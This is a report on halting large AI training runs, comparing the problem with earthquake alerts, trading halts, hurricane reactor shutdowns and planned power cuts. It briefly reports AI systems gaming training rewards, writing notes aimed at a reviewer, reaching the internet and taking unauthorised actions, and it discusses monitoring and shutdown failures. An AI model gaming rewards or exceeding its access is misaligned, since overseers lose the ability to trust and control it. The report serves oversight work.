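Halting pretraining is far less urgent, because the model has no tools. Ten more minutes in a 90-day run add less than 0.01% to the model's training. A laboratory that halts pretraining over concerns about the finished model's capabilities can take hours to shut down the run without losing anything.

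### Stopping at once or saving first

One argument for stopping a run immediately is that it costs little. If a run on 100,000 GPUs saves a checkpoint every hundred steps, stopping it loses at most about $275,000 of unsaved work, and training that taught the model something unwanted may not be worth keeping anyway. Waiting for certainty can also let real problems continue. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false positives, which kept those environments in training too long.

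A laboratory that halts a run before investigating an alert will sometimes pay for a false alarm. A ten-minute restart on 100,000 GPUs costs about $83,000. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity being monitored. If all 100,000 GPUs were running models under that monitoring, the overhead would cost $2.4 million a day, about the cost of 29 restarts. A laboratory willing to spend that much on detection can afford to stop a run on a doubtful alert.

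The main reason to stop a run in an orderly way is to preserve evidence. To find out why its models misbehaved, Anthropic reruns them with targeted changes to their surroundings and inspects their internal state, which requires the weights. If an operator kills a run before the trainer has saved the weights, the exact version of the model that caused the alert may be lost. Records of the model's commands are also needed to identify which outside systems it touched and who should be told. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

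An operator can stop the model from acting and still preserve evidence by cutting off its tools immediately, then saving the weights and logs. This fails when the operator can't cut off the tools without ending the training job. If the two share machines, as in DeepSeek's earlier design, ending the job may be the only quick way to stop the model. A run of that design should save its state at every step, so that investigators have something to examine after a sudden stop.

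Filler computation doesn't need the model, so the site can still lower its power gradually after the model has stopped within seconds.

### What to do with the saved weights

After a halt over a model's behavior, the newest complete checkpoint may be the worst one to restart from.

In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview. The model was reward hacking, or finding ways to earn a high score without doing the task. It had also begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that did not mention one. Anthropic changed the training environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these behaviours. In September OpenAI abandoned the model that had reached the internet, even though the scoring in that run already penalised this. According to TechSpot, the company plans a new run with additional alignment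 improvements.

Rolling back that far requires old copies. A run that saves every few minutes and keeps only its last two checkpoints can go back only a few minutes. Keeping one 24 TB checkpoint for each day of a 90-day run takes 2,160 TB, which would cost about $43,000 a month at a hypothetical $20 per terabyte. On 5,000 GPUs, repeating three days of training costs $1.8 million, and restarting after 60 days would cost $36 million. Daily copies therefore cost little compared with the training they could save, but they help only if someone can tell which of them came before the problem. An early copy might have the same tendency in a form that nobody has noticed yet.

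The laboratory also has to guard the checkpoint it saves, because anyone who obtains the full checkpoint and enough GPUs could continue the run. Each site that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. The laboratory therefore needs to keep fewer copies of a halted model than of one still training normally, give few people access, and forbid loading it without approval. Deleting the weights would prevent a restart more surely, but it would end the investigation, and an outsider couldn't confirm that no copy remained. It makes sense to postpone the decision to delete until the laboratory understands what went wrong.

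### A government pause button

The pauses of 2026 were the companies' own decisions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt or prevent training above a set amount of computation, whatever the developer wanted.

The computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, and the speed of a cluster in FLOPS, operations per second. Regulatory proposals often cite thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP for a run and 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster. Computation is only an indirect sign of danger, but a regulator can count it before the model exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer it to tests of dangerous capabilities, which can't reveal risks that nobody has thought to test for.

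The proposal has three parts:

- **Hardware controls** would limit how much computation chips can do or how many can work together, or make them depend on a licence.
- **Tracking** would follow chips from the factory to the user through a global registry and checks on buyers.
- **Legal rules** would cover exports and the number of chips that manufacturers may produce.

Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of the mechanisms from 2024 work by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on verifying and enforcing international AI agreements. They modeled the overall regime partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

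Their thresholds and framework set out when a halt would apply, but not how much time a developer would have to carry it out. For a fixed ceiling this hardly matters, because the operator can calculate in advance when a run will reach it:

$$t = \frac{10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{20}\ \text{FLOPS}} = 100{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 28\ \text{hours}$$

An H100 GPU performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, so about 100,000 of them have a rated speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. The Atlanta site, with the capacity of 769,000 H100s, would reach the ceiling in under four hours at its rated speed. Real runs take longer because they never sustain that speed, but the operator still knows before starting that the run will have to end. If the chips enforced the cap, it would work like a cloud reservation with a fixed end date.

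Notice matters if a regulator lowers the ceiling during a run or switches a cluster off remotely. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly, and they suggest hardware that could shut down oversized clusters remotely or automatically. A remote shutdown without warning would affect a training run in the same way as a power cut. It could also disturb the grid. Stopping six sites the size of the Atlanta site in the same second would remove as much demand as Virginia lost on 22 July 2026.

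A government may have good reason to give no warning, because a developer determined to continue could use a day's notice to send the whole checkpoint abroad. The weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters take up 8 TB, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry in under two hours. A cooperative developer needs only minutes to save a checkpoint. An order could require training to stop immediately, let the trainers save under supervision, and allow the site to reduce its power at the rate its utility permits.

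### Objections to a compulsory halt

Verifying a halt is difficult because training looks much like other computing from the outside. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose supply-chain audits and reviews of computing logs, which they compare to tax audits. Audits find violations after they happen, though, while a halt has to be confirmed within hours. An electricity meter would show power use falling when a large run stopped, but it couldn't show whether the site had switched to permitted work or was continuing the same run more slowly.

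A fixed ceiling on computation also becomes outdated as better methods get more capability out of the same amount. The proposed remedy is an expert panel that revises the limit, using broad capability tests to show when models reach a known level with less computation than before. The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission update its computing thresholds without full approval from Parliament. A pause button would also need a second trigger for incidents, because even an up-to-date ceiling would probably have missed the events behind the pauses of 2026, which were discovered through models' behavior in evaluations and reinforcement learning.

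Enforcement would be easiest if the chips themselves could not exceed a cap. Not all of the proposed mechanisms are ready, particularly those that require changes to hardware. Data centres are already full of GPUs without such controls, and for those a government would have to rely on inspections, fines and seizures. These can deter a company with a known address and a business to protect, but they are much weaker against a state that runs its own programme.

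The objection that halting a run helps competitors has already changed one company's policy. Anthropic's revised policy rests on the argument that if one developer pauses while others press on without strong safeguards, the result may be a less safe world. The usual reply is that everyone should pause together, and Anthropic calls for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the pace of development. Lawfulness matters because rivals who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. TechSpot reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's support for a slowdown proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A government order would largely remove that problem at home but would not bind developers in other countries. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want a global regime, though they don't claim that the political will for one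 exists.

In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing means laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. A pause that ends when the safety work is done makes more sense than one that ends on a set date, but it leaves a company under market pressure to judge whether its own work is done.

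In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped valuable work for days or weeks, which shows that a company can pause on its own despite competition. But the pauses were partial, and on 1 September, four days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI said it would release Astra soon. Neither company has yet had to hold back a leading model for months while a rival moved ahead.

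## Warnings measured in seconds: earthquake alerts and trading halts

Stock exchanges and railways in earthquake zones need stops that take effect within seconds, before anyone can discuss them. Their operators decide in advance what threshold triggers a stop, what action to take and what rules govern restarting. Investigators have published detailed accounts of how these stops performed in real emergencies, which makes the stops useful templates for halting a training run within seconds.

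### How a train brakes before the shaking arrives

An earthquake sends out fast primary waves (P-waves), which usually do little damage, and slower secondary waves (S-waves), which shake the ground much harder. A warning system can gain time by detecting the P-waves and by placing sensors near the source, because electronic signals travel faster than both kinds of wave.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's accident investigation report, *鉄道事故調査報告書* (2024), gives exact timings for a magnitude-6.1 earthquake off Fukushima on 16 March 2022. A Shinkansen (high-speed) train was travelling at 154 km/h, about 93 km from the epicentre.

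| Seconds after the earthquake began | Event |
|---|---|
| 16.5 | A sensor beside the track detects the P-wave |
| 18.4 | The system estimates the earthquake's size and raises the alarm |
| About 19 | A substation cuts power to the line |
| 19.6 | The train detects the loss of power and brakes |
| 20.4 | The driver also applies the emergency brake |
| 25.5 | The national weather agency issues its public warning |
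| 29.8 | The strongest shaking reaches the sensor |
| 51.6 | The train stops |

The train began braking three seconds after the first wave arrived and ten seconds before the strongest shaking. The driver reacted less than a second later, but only because the automatic system had already cut the power. Losing power triggers the train's brakes, so nobody has to send it a message.

Any one of three conditions triggers the power cut:

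- A sensor detects a P-wave, and the system calculates that the coming shaking could damage the railway's structures.
- A sensor measures shaking above a fixed limit.
- The weather agency issues an earthquake warning.

### Japan's high-speed trains in 2011

The magnitude-9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 showed why the railway needs more than one trigger. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2013), a sensor on the coastal island of Kinkazan detected the P-wave, but the system's estimate was too low to trigger a power cut. A very large earthquake can seem smaller at its start than it turns out to be. At 14:47:03, 45 seconds after the earthquake began, the same sensor measured shaking above its fixed limit, about an eighth of the acceleration of gravity, and the substation immediately cut the power.

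The train operator, JR East (2011), says the sensor detected the earthquake 12 to 15 seconds before shaking strong enough to suspend services reached Sendai. Government of Japan (2013) says braking began about 10 seconds before the tremors. The two figures are consistent, because the Government of Japan's *Lessons from Disasters* gives a delay of about three seconds between the power cut and the brakes.

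Ten trains were running between stations in the worst-shaken part of the line, at least six of them at about 270 km/h. All ten braked automatically and stopped without derailing. An eleventh, a test train entering Sendai station at 72 km/h, derailed after slowing to about 14 km/h, and nobody on board was hurt. The Board thinks the train's low speed limited the damage. It also credits the stronger viaducts that JR East had built since an earlier derailment, so the warning system alone doesn't explain why the other ten stopped safely.

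The warning was much shorter than the time the trains needed to stop. Stopping from 270 km/h takes 56 seconds at the 2022 train's braking rate of 4.8 km/h per second. But according to the Japanese government, the trains had slowed to about 100 km/h before the strongest shaking arrived. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so they had lost 86% of their kinetic energy by then.

The Board's comparison of four Shinkansen derailments shows how much the lead time depends on distance.

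| Earthquake | Distance from epicentre | Speed when the earthquake struck | Speed at derailment | Axles derailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niigata, 2004 | 9.6 km | 204 km/h | 200 km/h | 22 of 40 |
| Tohoku, 2011 | 172 km | 72 km/h | 14 km/h | 2 of 40 |
| Kumamoto, 2016 | 12 km | 79 km/h | 78 km/h | 22 of 24 |
| Fukushima, 2022 | 94 km | 154 km/h | 0 km/h | 60 of 68 |

The trains near the epicentre had almost no time to brake. The 2022 train had been stationary for more than a minute when a second earthquake, of magnitude 7.4, derailed it. Six of its 75 passengers had minor injuries. The train had stopped in 32 seconds, but trains did not run again between Fukushima and Sendai until 14 April, 29 days after the derailment, and the normal timetable resumed on 13 May.

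After 2011, JR East (2012) planned to increase its sensors from 97 to 127 and expected to detect some earthquakes 2 to 2.5 seconds sooner. At the 2022 braking rate, a train would slow by a further 12 km/h in 2.5 seconds. By 2022 the company had 135 sensors and also received data from instruments on the sea floor.

### ShakeAlert in the western United States

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, which covers California, Oregon and Washington. Its computers estimate an earthquake's location and magnitude from the first waves. Partner organisations then send alerts to phones and to automatic equipment, such as train controls and pipeline valves.

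ShakeAlert is rarely wrong about whether an earthquake has happened. Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, examined the 95 events between October 2019 and September 2023 that the system rated at magnitude 4.5 or above, its threshold for public alerts, and found that 94 were real earthquakes. The system located six of these so badly that they counted as "false" under its own definition, and it produced no solution for four other earthquakes above the threshold. Most of these errors occurred at the edges of the sensor network.

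The threshold is set below the magnitude at which damage is likely because the system sometimes underestimates an earthquake. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) gives different figures for the same period, with 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes. The earthquakes that triggered those alerts caused only light shaking and little damage, so the record shows that ShakeAlert detects earthquakes reliably but not how much harm it would prevent in a severe one.

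Sending the alert can use up much of the lead time. The Congressional Research Service reports that phone apps generally delivered alerts within five seconds, while messages through the government's wireless emergency system often arrived after the shaking had started.

Metrolink, the commuter railway around Los Angeles, avoids the phone network by linking ShakeAlert to its train controls, which slow or stop trains automatically. Mass Transit's *Metrolink to deploy Earthquake Early Warning System during worldwide earthquake drill* reports that the current version has covered all of Metrolink's own tracks since 2023. The system has slowed trains several times, and in April 2025 it halted three in response to a magnitude-5.2 earthquake in San Diego County. Metrolink also uses the data to send inspectors to track that may need repair before normal service resumes. It rehearses the procedure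 in an annual earthquake drill, slowing participating trains for several minutes.

The most serious false alarm came on 4 December 2025, when phones received alerts for a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. FOX 10 Phoenix's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) quotes a USGS scientist as saying that an alert needs data from at least four sensors. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) reports that five sensors had sent misleading data. Three shared faulty communications with Reno, one was broken, and one had picked up local noise. The four-sensor rule assumes that sensors fail independently, but three of these five did not. Staff on watch checked the data and withdrew the alert, but phones had already received it.

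Some people who receive a correct earthquake alert feel almost no shaking. In June 2026 a magnitude-5.6 earthquake struck near Willits in northern California. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) reports that people as far away as Oakland received a warning because the system alerts anyone likely to experience even "weak" shaking. *California's earthquake warning system notified over one million people*, from the California Governor's Office, states that the alerts arrived before the shaking began, but also quotes the governor as saying that they arrived "when shaking began". People close to the epicentre probably had little or no warning.

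### How stock exchanges halt trading

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all US stocks when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls too far below the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

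The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. During a halt, traders can enter and cancel orders. Each stock then reopens with an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price. Traders get no separate warning, but everyone can see how close the index is to the threshold.

In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 9% and recovered much of the loss within minutes. The fall did not trigger a trading halt because the threshold was then 10%, so regulators later lowered the threshold.

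The current rules had their first real test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Fall at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | 5.2% |

Trading resumed after 15 minutes each time, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market, and it recommended keeping the thresholds. But the group was judging a system its own members had run, and there is no way to know how far prices would have fallen without the halts. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped.

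A known threshold may speed up selling, because investors who fear being unable to trade during a halt try to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how investors who have borrowed to buy shares cut their holdings as the threshold approaches, which makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

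China's experience in January 2016 fits that prediction. New rules imposed a 15-minute halt when the main index fell 5% and closed the market at 7%. On 4 January the index reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming, and on 7 January it did so in about one minute. Regulators suspended the system after four trading days. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone still wanting to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. But bad news was also driving prices down, which makes it hard to separate the two causes.

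March 2020 provides little evidence about the magnet effect. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, after prices had already fallen overnight, so there was hardly any time for a rush towards the threshold. The index approached the threshold later in the trading day only on 18 March.

### What a training run can borrow

**Stopping when a signal disappears** would help most with halts over a model's behaviour. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, the run continued for about two and a half hours. A laboratory could give the model access to its tools for one minute at a time, with the monitoring system renewing the permission. If the monitoring or the shutdown command failed, the access would run out. The trainer's weights would stay in memory, so a false alarm would lose only the unfinished attempts. For grid warnings, a laboratory that loses its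 connection to the grid operator should save a checkpoint and keep the run going, since communication faults are probably more common than power emergencies.

A system with several independent triggers is less likely to miss a real emergency. A training site could act on a voltage drop, a coolant alarm or a message from the utility, whichever came first. To limit false alarms, it could act on each type of alarm only when two sensors agree, provided that they don't share a cable, power supply or network switch. The right balance depends on how much harm a needless stop does compared with a missed one.

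An alert can have a low threshold if the first response to it costs little. Metrolink can slow a train without ending its journey, and a training site could pause its calculations for a minute without ending the job. The pause would cost about $8,300 on 100,000 GPUs at $5 per GPU-hour, a tenth of the cost of a ten-minute restart. An earthquake alert would be a sensible trigger for a site in California or Japan, because idle processors take much longer to overheat if the coolant pumps stop. The site would still need its power floor or batteries to keep the pause from disturbing the grid.

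Thresholds also need enough space between them. Coolant can warm by 10 °C in 30 seconds after a fault. At that rate, a site that pauses its GPUs at one temperature and shuts them down 2 °C higher has only six seconds between the two. The pause may not take effect before the shutdown begins, much as China's second trading halt came almost immediately after the first.

The biggest difference is that a train, unlike a training run, has no data to save. Every second of braking makes a crash less severe, but a half-written checkpoint is useless. The closest equivalent to braking would be sending small gradient records like TierCheck's to durable storage instead of memory. Each record that arrived before the shock would then reduce the lost work by one step.

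Restarting a training run also differs from reopening a stock exchange. An exchange can reopen after 15 minutes because the pause gives traders time to reconsider, whether or not anything has been repaired. A training run that stopped because of a failed pump or a model's behaviour has a fault that won't go away on its own. It needs an inspection before it restarts, as on a railway, where someone inspects the line first and trains may then run slowly. The written rule should name who inspects the site, what they must find before the job resumes, and how often the job saves its progress until the site has proved stable.

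## Warnings measured in hours and days: storms, planned power cuts and smelters

A warning that comes hours or days ahead gives people time to decide, unlike an earthquake alert. But the forecast can change in the meantime, and a stop that takes ten hours can still begin too late. Nuclear plants in the path of hurricanes have dealt with both problems for decades.

### Reactors that stop before the wind arrives

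A nuclear reactor needs electricity even after it has shut down, to run the pumps that carry away the heat its fuel keeps giving off. The pumps normally run on grid power, which a hurricane is likely to cut, so US plants have diesel generators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also requires each plant to cope for a set time without the grid or the diesels. NRC's *Station Blackout* (1988) puts that time at 2 to 16 hours, depending on how many diesels a plant has, how reliably they start, how often the site loses grid power and how long repairs take. The minimum target for each diesel is to start on 95% of attempts. Two independent diesels that just met this target would both fail about once in 400 attempts.

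The best-known hurricane rule grew out of this requirement. *When the Hurricanes Came, Nuclear Plants and Operators Were Ready*, from NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade body, describes it as a general duty to shut down at least two hours before winds of 73 mph reach the site. But the original rule did not apply to every plant, according to *Station Blackout* (Murley, 1989), a letter from the NRC to an industry group. Some plants that had to cope with a blackout for eight hours could reduce this to four if they promised the early shutdown. Others could install an extra power source instead. A training site could make the same trade, installing less battery capacity if its operator commits to stopping early.

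Turkey Point, a two-reactor plant south of Miami, used its hurricane procedure in August 1992, when Hurricane Andrew headed straight for it. *Effect of Hurricane Andrew on the Turkey Point Nuclear Generating Station* (1993), a joint review by the NRC and the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, describes each stage of the response.

| Date | Warning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August | Andrew becomes a named tropical storm | Staff start plotting its position |
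| 21 August | The storm is about 800 miles away | Staff tie down or remove loose equipment and fill sandbags |
| 23 August, morning | Hurricane warning for the coast | The plant declares the lowest class of emergency and prepares for the strongest category of storm |
| 23 August, by noon | The storm is still heading for the site | The manager orders both reactors to shut down that evening |
| 23 August, 6 pm and 8 pm | | The first reactor begins to shut down, then the second |
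| 24 August, about 4 am | The storm passes over the plant | Grid power fails during the storm, and the diesels take over |

The plant's owner, Florida Power & Light (FPL), expected an orderly shutdown to take eight hours and staggered the two reactors' shutdowns by two hours. With the two-hour margin before the wind, the total was 12 hours, and the first shutdown began about 12 hours before the predicted landfall. That implies a predicted arrival at about 6 am, but the storm came roughly two hours early, which used up the whole margin. If the second reactor had needed its full eight hours, it would have finished with the hurricane overhead. In fact, both were safely shut down well before the worst winds.

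Turkey Point's own procedure required both reactors to be shut down two hours before hurricane-force winds, but its formal commitment to the NRC was only to begin shutting down by then. Shutdown took eight hours, so a plant that only met the commitment would have had six hours of work left when the wind arrived. A curtailment clause that requires a data centre to "begin reducing load" within 30 minutes has the same gap, because it sets no deadline for finishing. PJM's rejected plan avoided this by requiring utilities to "initiate and complete" the cut.

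The staff kept the reactors hot instead of taking them to a full cold shutdown, because hot reactors could still make steam to drive a backup set of cooling pumps. They also stationed operators inside the diesel buildings before the storm, since nobody would be able to walk there during it. They were planning for failures after the stop, and there were many. The plant lost all outside communications for about four hours, and mobile phones were unreliable afterwards because the storm had wrecked the base stations. A training site whose restart depends on an engineer's approval by phone should settle the conditions for restarting before a storm arrives.

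Grid power was out for more than five days. It was unreliable when it returned, and the staff kept the diesel generators running for about two more days. The repeated power cuts at Nebius in March 2026 are a reason for training sites to be just as cautious.

### A shutdown still under way when the grid failed

Waterford 3, a reactor in Louisiana, had very different amounts of time to spare when it prepared for Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and Hurricane Ida in 2021.

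| | Katrina | Ida |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown begins | 28 August, 11:00 | 29 August, 08:00 |
| Grid power fails | 29 August, 08:00 | 29 August, 18:04 |
| Time between the two | 21 hours | 10 hours |

Before Katrina, the plant told NRC (2005) that it expected its long-term cooling system to be running 14 hours after the start, about two hours before hurricane-force winds. Ida strengthened much faster. According to NRC's presentation *Emergency Response During COVID-19*, Wednesday's forecasts put its winds at 80 mph, and it came ashore on Sunday at 150 mph. The first forecast of hurricane-force winds at the plant itself was issued at 22:00 on Saturday, and the shutdown began ten hours later.

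The reactor was off within about two and a half hours, but it was still being cooled down when the grid failed. According to NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 29, 2021* (2021), the staff had already isolated a set of emergency water tanks, which the rules allow once the reactor coolant is below 350 °F. The diesels worked throughout, but the coolant warmed up again when the power went. Instruments indicated that it had passed 350 °F, and the staff considered the plant in breach of its operating rules for about 43 minutes. An engineering review in October concluded that the average temperature, which the rules refer to, had never reached the limit, and the plant withdrew that part of its report.

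The incident turned out to be harmless, but it happened because the staff removed a protection before the stop was complete. A training operator could make a similar mistake by deleting the previous checkpoint, or releasing the standby storage, while the final save is still running.

If Waterford had started shutting down at the first forecast and needed the 14 hours it allowed in 2005, it would have finished by noon, six hours before the grid failed. But starting that early risks an unnecessary shutdown, as happened at Turkey Point in September 2017. With Hurricane Irma approaching, FPL (2017) shut down one of the two reactors early on a Saturday morning. The storm's track then shifted, and the company left the other one running because it no longer expected hurricane-force winds. Because the shutdowns were staggered, the false alarm stopped one reactor instead of two. The second reactor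 stopped anyway the following evening, which World Nuclear News' *Nuclear units weather Hurricane Irma* attributes to a "valve issue".

A site with several training runs could stagger their shutdowns in the same way when it has a day's warning. It would first stop the run that takes longest to save, and keep the others going until the forecast becomes more certain.

### Power cuts announced two days ahead

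In dry, windy weather, a damaged power line can start a wildfire. California's utilities reduce the risk by switching lines off before the wind arrives, a practice called a Public Safety Power Shutoff. The same utility sends the warning and switches off the lines, so this should be one of the easiest warnings to deliver.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, sends messages in stages. The first two columns below are based on PG&E (2025), and the third lists actions a training site could take at each stage.

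| Message | Timing | Response at a training site |
|---|---|---|
| Priority notification | When the utility opens its emergency centre; goes to public safety agencies | None, unless the site is on the list |
| Watch | One or two days before the cut | Copy a checkpoint to another site and test it |
| Warning | One to four hours before the cut | Save, then stop in time to lower power gradually |
| Pending delay | When the cut is late but still possible | Keep training, and save more often |
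| Cancellation | Any time | Return to the normal schedule |
| Power off | When the cut happens | |
| Restoration | When power returns | Inspect, then restart with frequent saves |

Delay and cancellation messages for planned power cuts go out by phone, text and email, day and night. Without them, a training site that had stopped for a cut that never came would have to guess when to resume. Many other warning systems have no equivalent messages.

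These times are targets that PG&E describes to emergency managers as "forecast permitting", so a sudden change in the wind could remove the first message and perhaps the second. Even the minimum warning of one hour is twice the 30 minutes that co-located data centres get in Texas.

The California Public Utilities Commission's (CPUC) *Resolution ESRB-8* (2018) extended rules on planned power cuts to all the large investor-owned utilities, where previously they had applied only to San Diego's. It required customer notifications that were "feasible and appropriate", a phrase about as vague as "reasonable notice" in Texas. CPUC's *Decision Adopting De-Energization (Public Safety Power Shutoff) Guidelines* (2019) added more detailed guidelines on communication and notification in time for that year's fire season.

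Those guidelines were about four months old when PG&E made a series of large shutoffs in October 2019. The shutoffs went so badly that the commission called the company's top executives to an emergency meeting on 18 October about what CPUC's *Evolution of PSPS Guidelines* describes as "mistakes and operational gaps". The commission opened an investigation in November. In June 2021 it found that PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric had each broken the guidelines in many of their 2019 shutoffs (Larson, 2021, *CPUC faults utilities for failing to protect public safety*). It ordered financial remedies and corrective actions, and three weeks later it adopted its *Decision Adopting Phase 3 Revised and Additional Guidelines and Rules* (2021).

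San Diego's utility had worked under notice rules since 2012, so inexperience alone can't explain why messages failed to arrive. The penalty came some 20 months after the event, too late to help anyone who had lost power unprepared. The rules also grew more complicated, and by July 2022 they were spread over enough decisions that the commission's staff gathered them into CPUC's *Unofficial Compendium* (2022). An operator that depends on such notices can check whether they work by asking the utility for a test message before each fire season and seeing who receives it.

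California's reporting rule would transfer well to data centres. A utility there has to report to the commission within 10 days of every shutoff. If grid operators had to publish when they sent each curtailment notice and when the customer received it, a training operator could plan around how much notice customers actually get.

### A solar storm's long forecast and short confirmation

The sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of magnetised gas, called a coronal mass ejection. If the cloud hits the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field and drives currents through long power lines. This disturbance is called a geomagnetic storm. The Watchers' *G4* (2024) reports that a storm in October 2003 caused power cuts in Sweden and damaged transformers in South Africa. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) rates these storms from G1 to G5.

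The length of the warning follows from distance and speed:

$$t = \frac{d}{v}$$

The sun is about 150 million km away, so a cloud travelling at a constant 700 km per second takes about 60 hours to reach the Earth. Forecasters who see an eruption can therefore warn people one to three days ahead. But the severity of the storm depends largely on the direction of the magnetic field inside the cloud, which forecasters can currently measure only when the cloud passes a satellite about 1.5 million km from the Earth. That gives 36 minutes' notice of a cloud moving at 700 km per second, and 12.5 minutes' notice of a very fast one moving at 2,000 km per second.

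The storm of May 2024 went through both stages.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May | NOAA issues a G4 watch, with arrival possible from midday on 10 May |
| 10 May, 14:00 | US aviation forecasters expect the strongest effects late that night or early on Saturday |
| 10 May, 17:04 | The cloud has reached the DSCOVR satellite and will reach the Earth within 30 minutes |
| 10 May, 17:39 | The storm reaches G4 |
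| 10 May, 17:44 | NOAA issues an alert that the storm has reached G4 |

The longer-range forecasts gave the right day but not always the right hour. NOAA's *SWPC Issues Its First G4 Watch Since 2005* (2024) gives midday on the Friday as the earliest arrival, which was close. Poollicht.be (2024), a site for aurora watchers, expected the first cloud 24 to 36 hours after 18:34 on 9 May, but it arrived about an hour before that window opened. National Aviation Meteorologists' *Geomagnetic Storm Watch Briefing* (2024) forecast a peak that night, but went out less than four hours before the storm reached the forecast level. The storm was also stronger than forecast, reaching G5.

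The satellite gave a better warning. SpaceWeatherLive's *Coronal mass ejection impact, Severe G4 geomagnetic storm possible!* (2024) reported the arrival 35 minutes before the storm reached G4, almost exactly the lead time the formula gives for the measured speed of about 700 km per second. The official G4 alert, reproduced in *NOAA issues severe geomagnetic storm watch* (2024), came five minutes after the storm reached G4, so a training operator who subscribed only to that alert would have had no notice.

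The forecasting record before May was weaker. According to The Watchers, three G4 storms had occurred since December 2019, the latest on 23 March 2024. All three must have arrived without a G4 watch, because the May watch was the first since 2005. A G4 watch is therefore a useful reason to prepare, but the lack of one is poor evidence that no G4 storm is coming.

NOAA's messages list likely effects, such as trouble controlling voltage and protective equipment tripping, but don't prescribe a response. Operators of a training site could take a small action at each of the two stages. During a watch, they can save the run more often and keep a recent copy at another site. When the satellite detects the cloud, they can save once and continue training, because most such storms don't cut the power. A 20-minute save would have fitted into the 35 minutes of warning in May 2024, but not into the 12.5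 minutes before a very fast cloud arrives.

### What a smelter can sell

Unlike the operators described above, aluminium smelters are sometimes paid to stop. They also resemble a training site more closely than a reactor or a railway does. A smelter runs day and night and draws a nearly constant load of hundreds of megawatts, and an uncontrolled stop can ruin its process.

Smelters make aluminium by passing a very large current through a bath of molten minerals in steel-shelled cells called pots. Many pots connected in series form a potline. The current also keeps the bath at about 960 °C, so the pots start to cool as soon as the power stops. *Alba Reduction Line 1 Outage and Recovery*, a paper on an outage at the Bahraini smelter Alba, reports that outages shorter than two hours are usually manageable because enough heat remains to restart normally, but that the likelihood of a pot freezing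 rises sharply beyond four to six hours. Freezing can damage a pot permanently.

How long a smelter's pots can go without power depends on their design. Most modern pots have thinner linings, which probably leave them less time. Data centres accepted a similar loss of time when they moved their densest racks from air to liquid cooling.

The Australian Aluminium Council (2025) distinguishes two services that a smelter can offer the grid. *Interruptibility* is a short, complete loss of power to part or all of a potline, or to the whole smelter. *Flexibility* is running above or below normal power for seconds to hours without making the process too unstable. The council reports that the grid already needs more of both because wind and solar output varies.

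The Tiwai Point smelter in New Zealand buys power under a 20-year contract that gives its supplier, Meridian Energy, the right to ask it to use less. Meridian generates much of its power from dams. According to SMM's *Tiwai Point Aluminium Smelter to cut power usage by 185 megawatts*, Meridian asked for a cut of 100 MW because its lakes were low after little rain. About a week later, the smelter decided to cut 185 MW, or about 4% of the country's consumption. Lake levels fall slowly enough for the two companies to discuss a cut over days, and Meridian notifies the smelter directly, without the intermediaries that can delay an order in Texas.

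Deeper or repeated cuts are harder on the equipment. In 2008 the South African utility Eskom imposed a mandatory 10% cut, and the Hillside and Mozal smelters in southern Africa lowered the current in their potlines by 20 to 25 kiloamperes. They managed this by turning off the air blowers that normally cooled the pots, which kept more heat in. Two other smelters tried varying their power regularly but stopped because some pots became unstable or less efficient.

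### Where the match breaks

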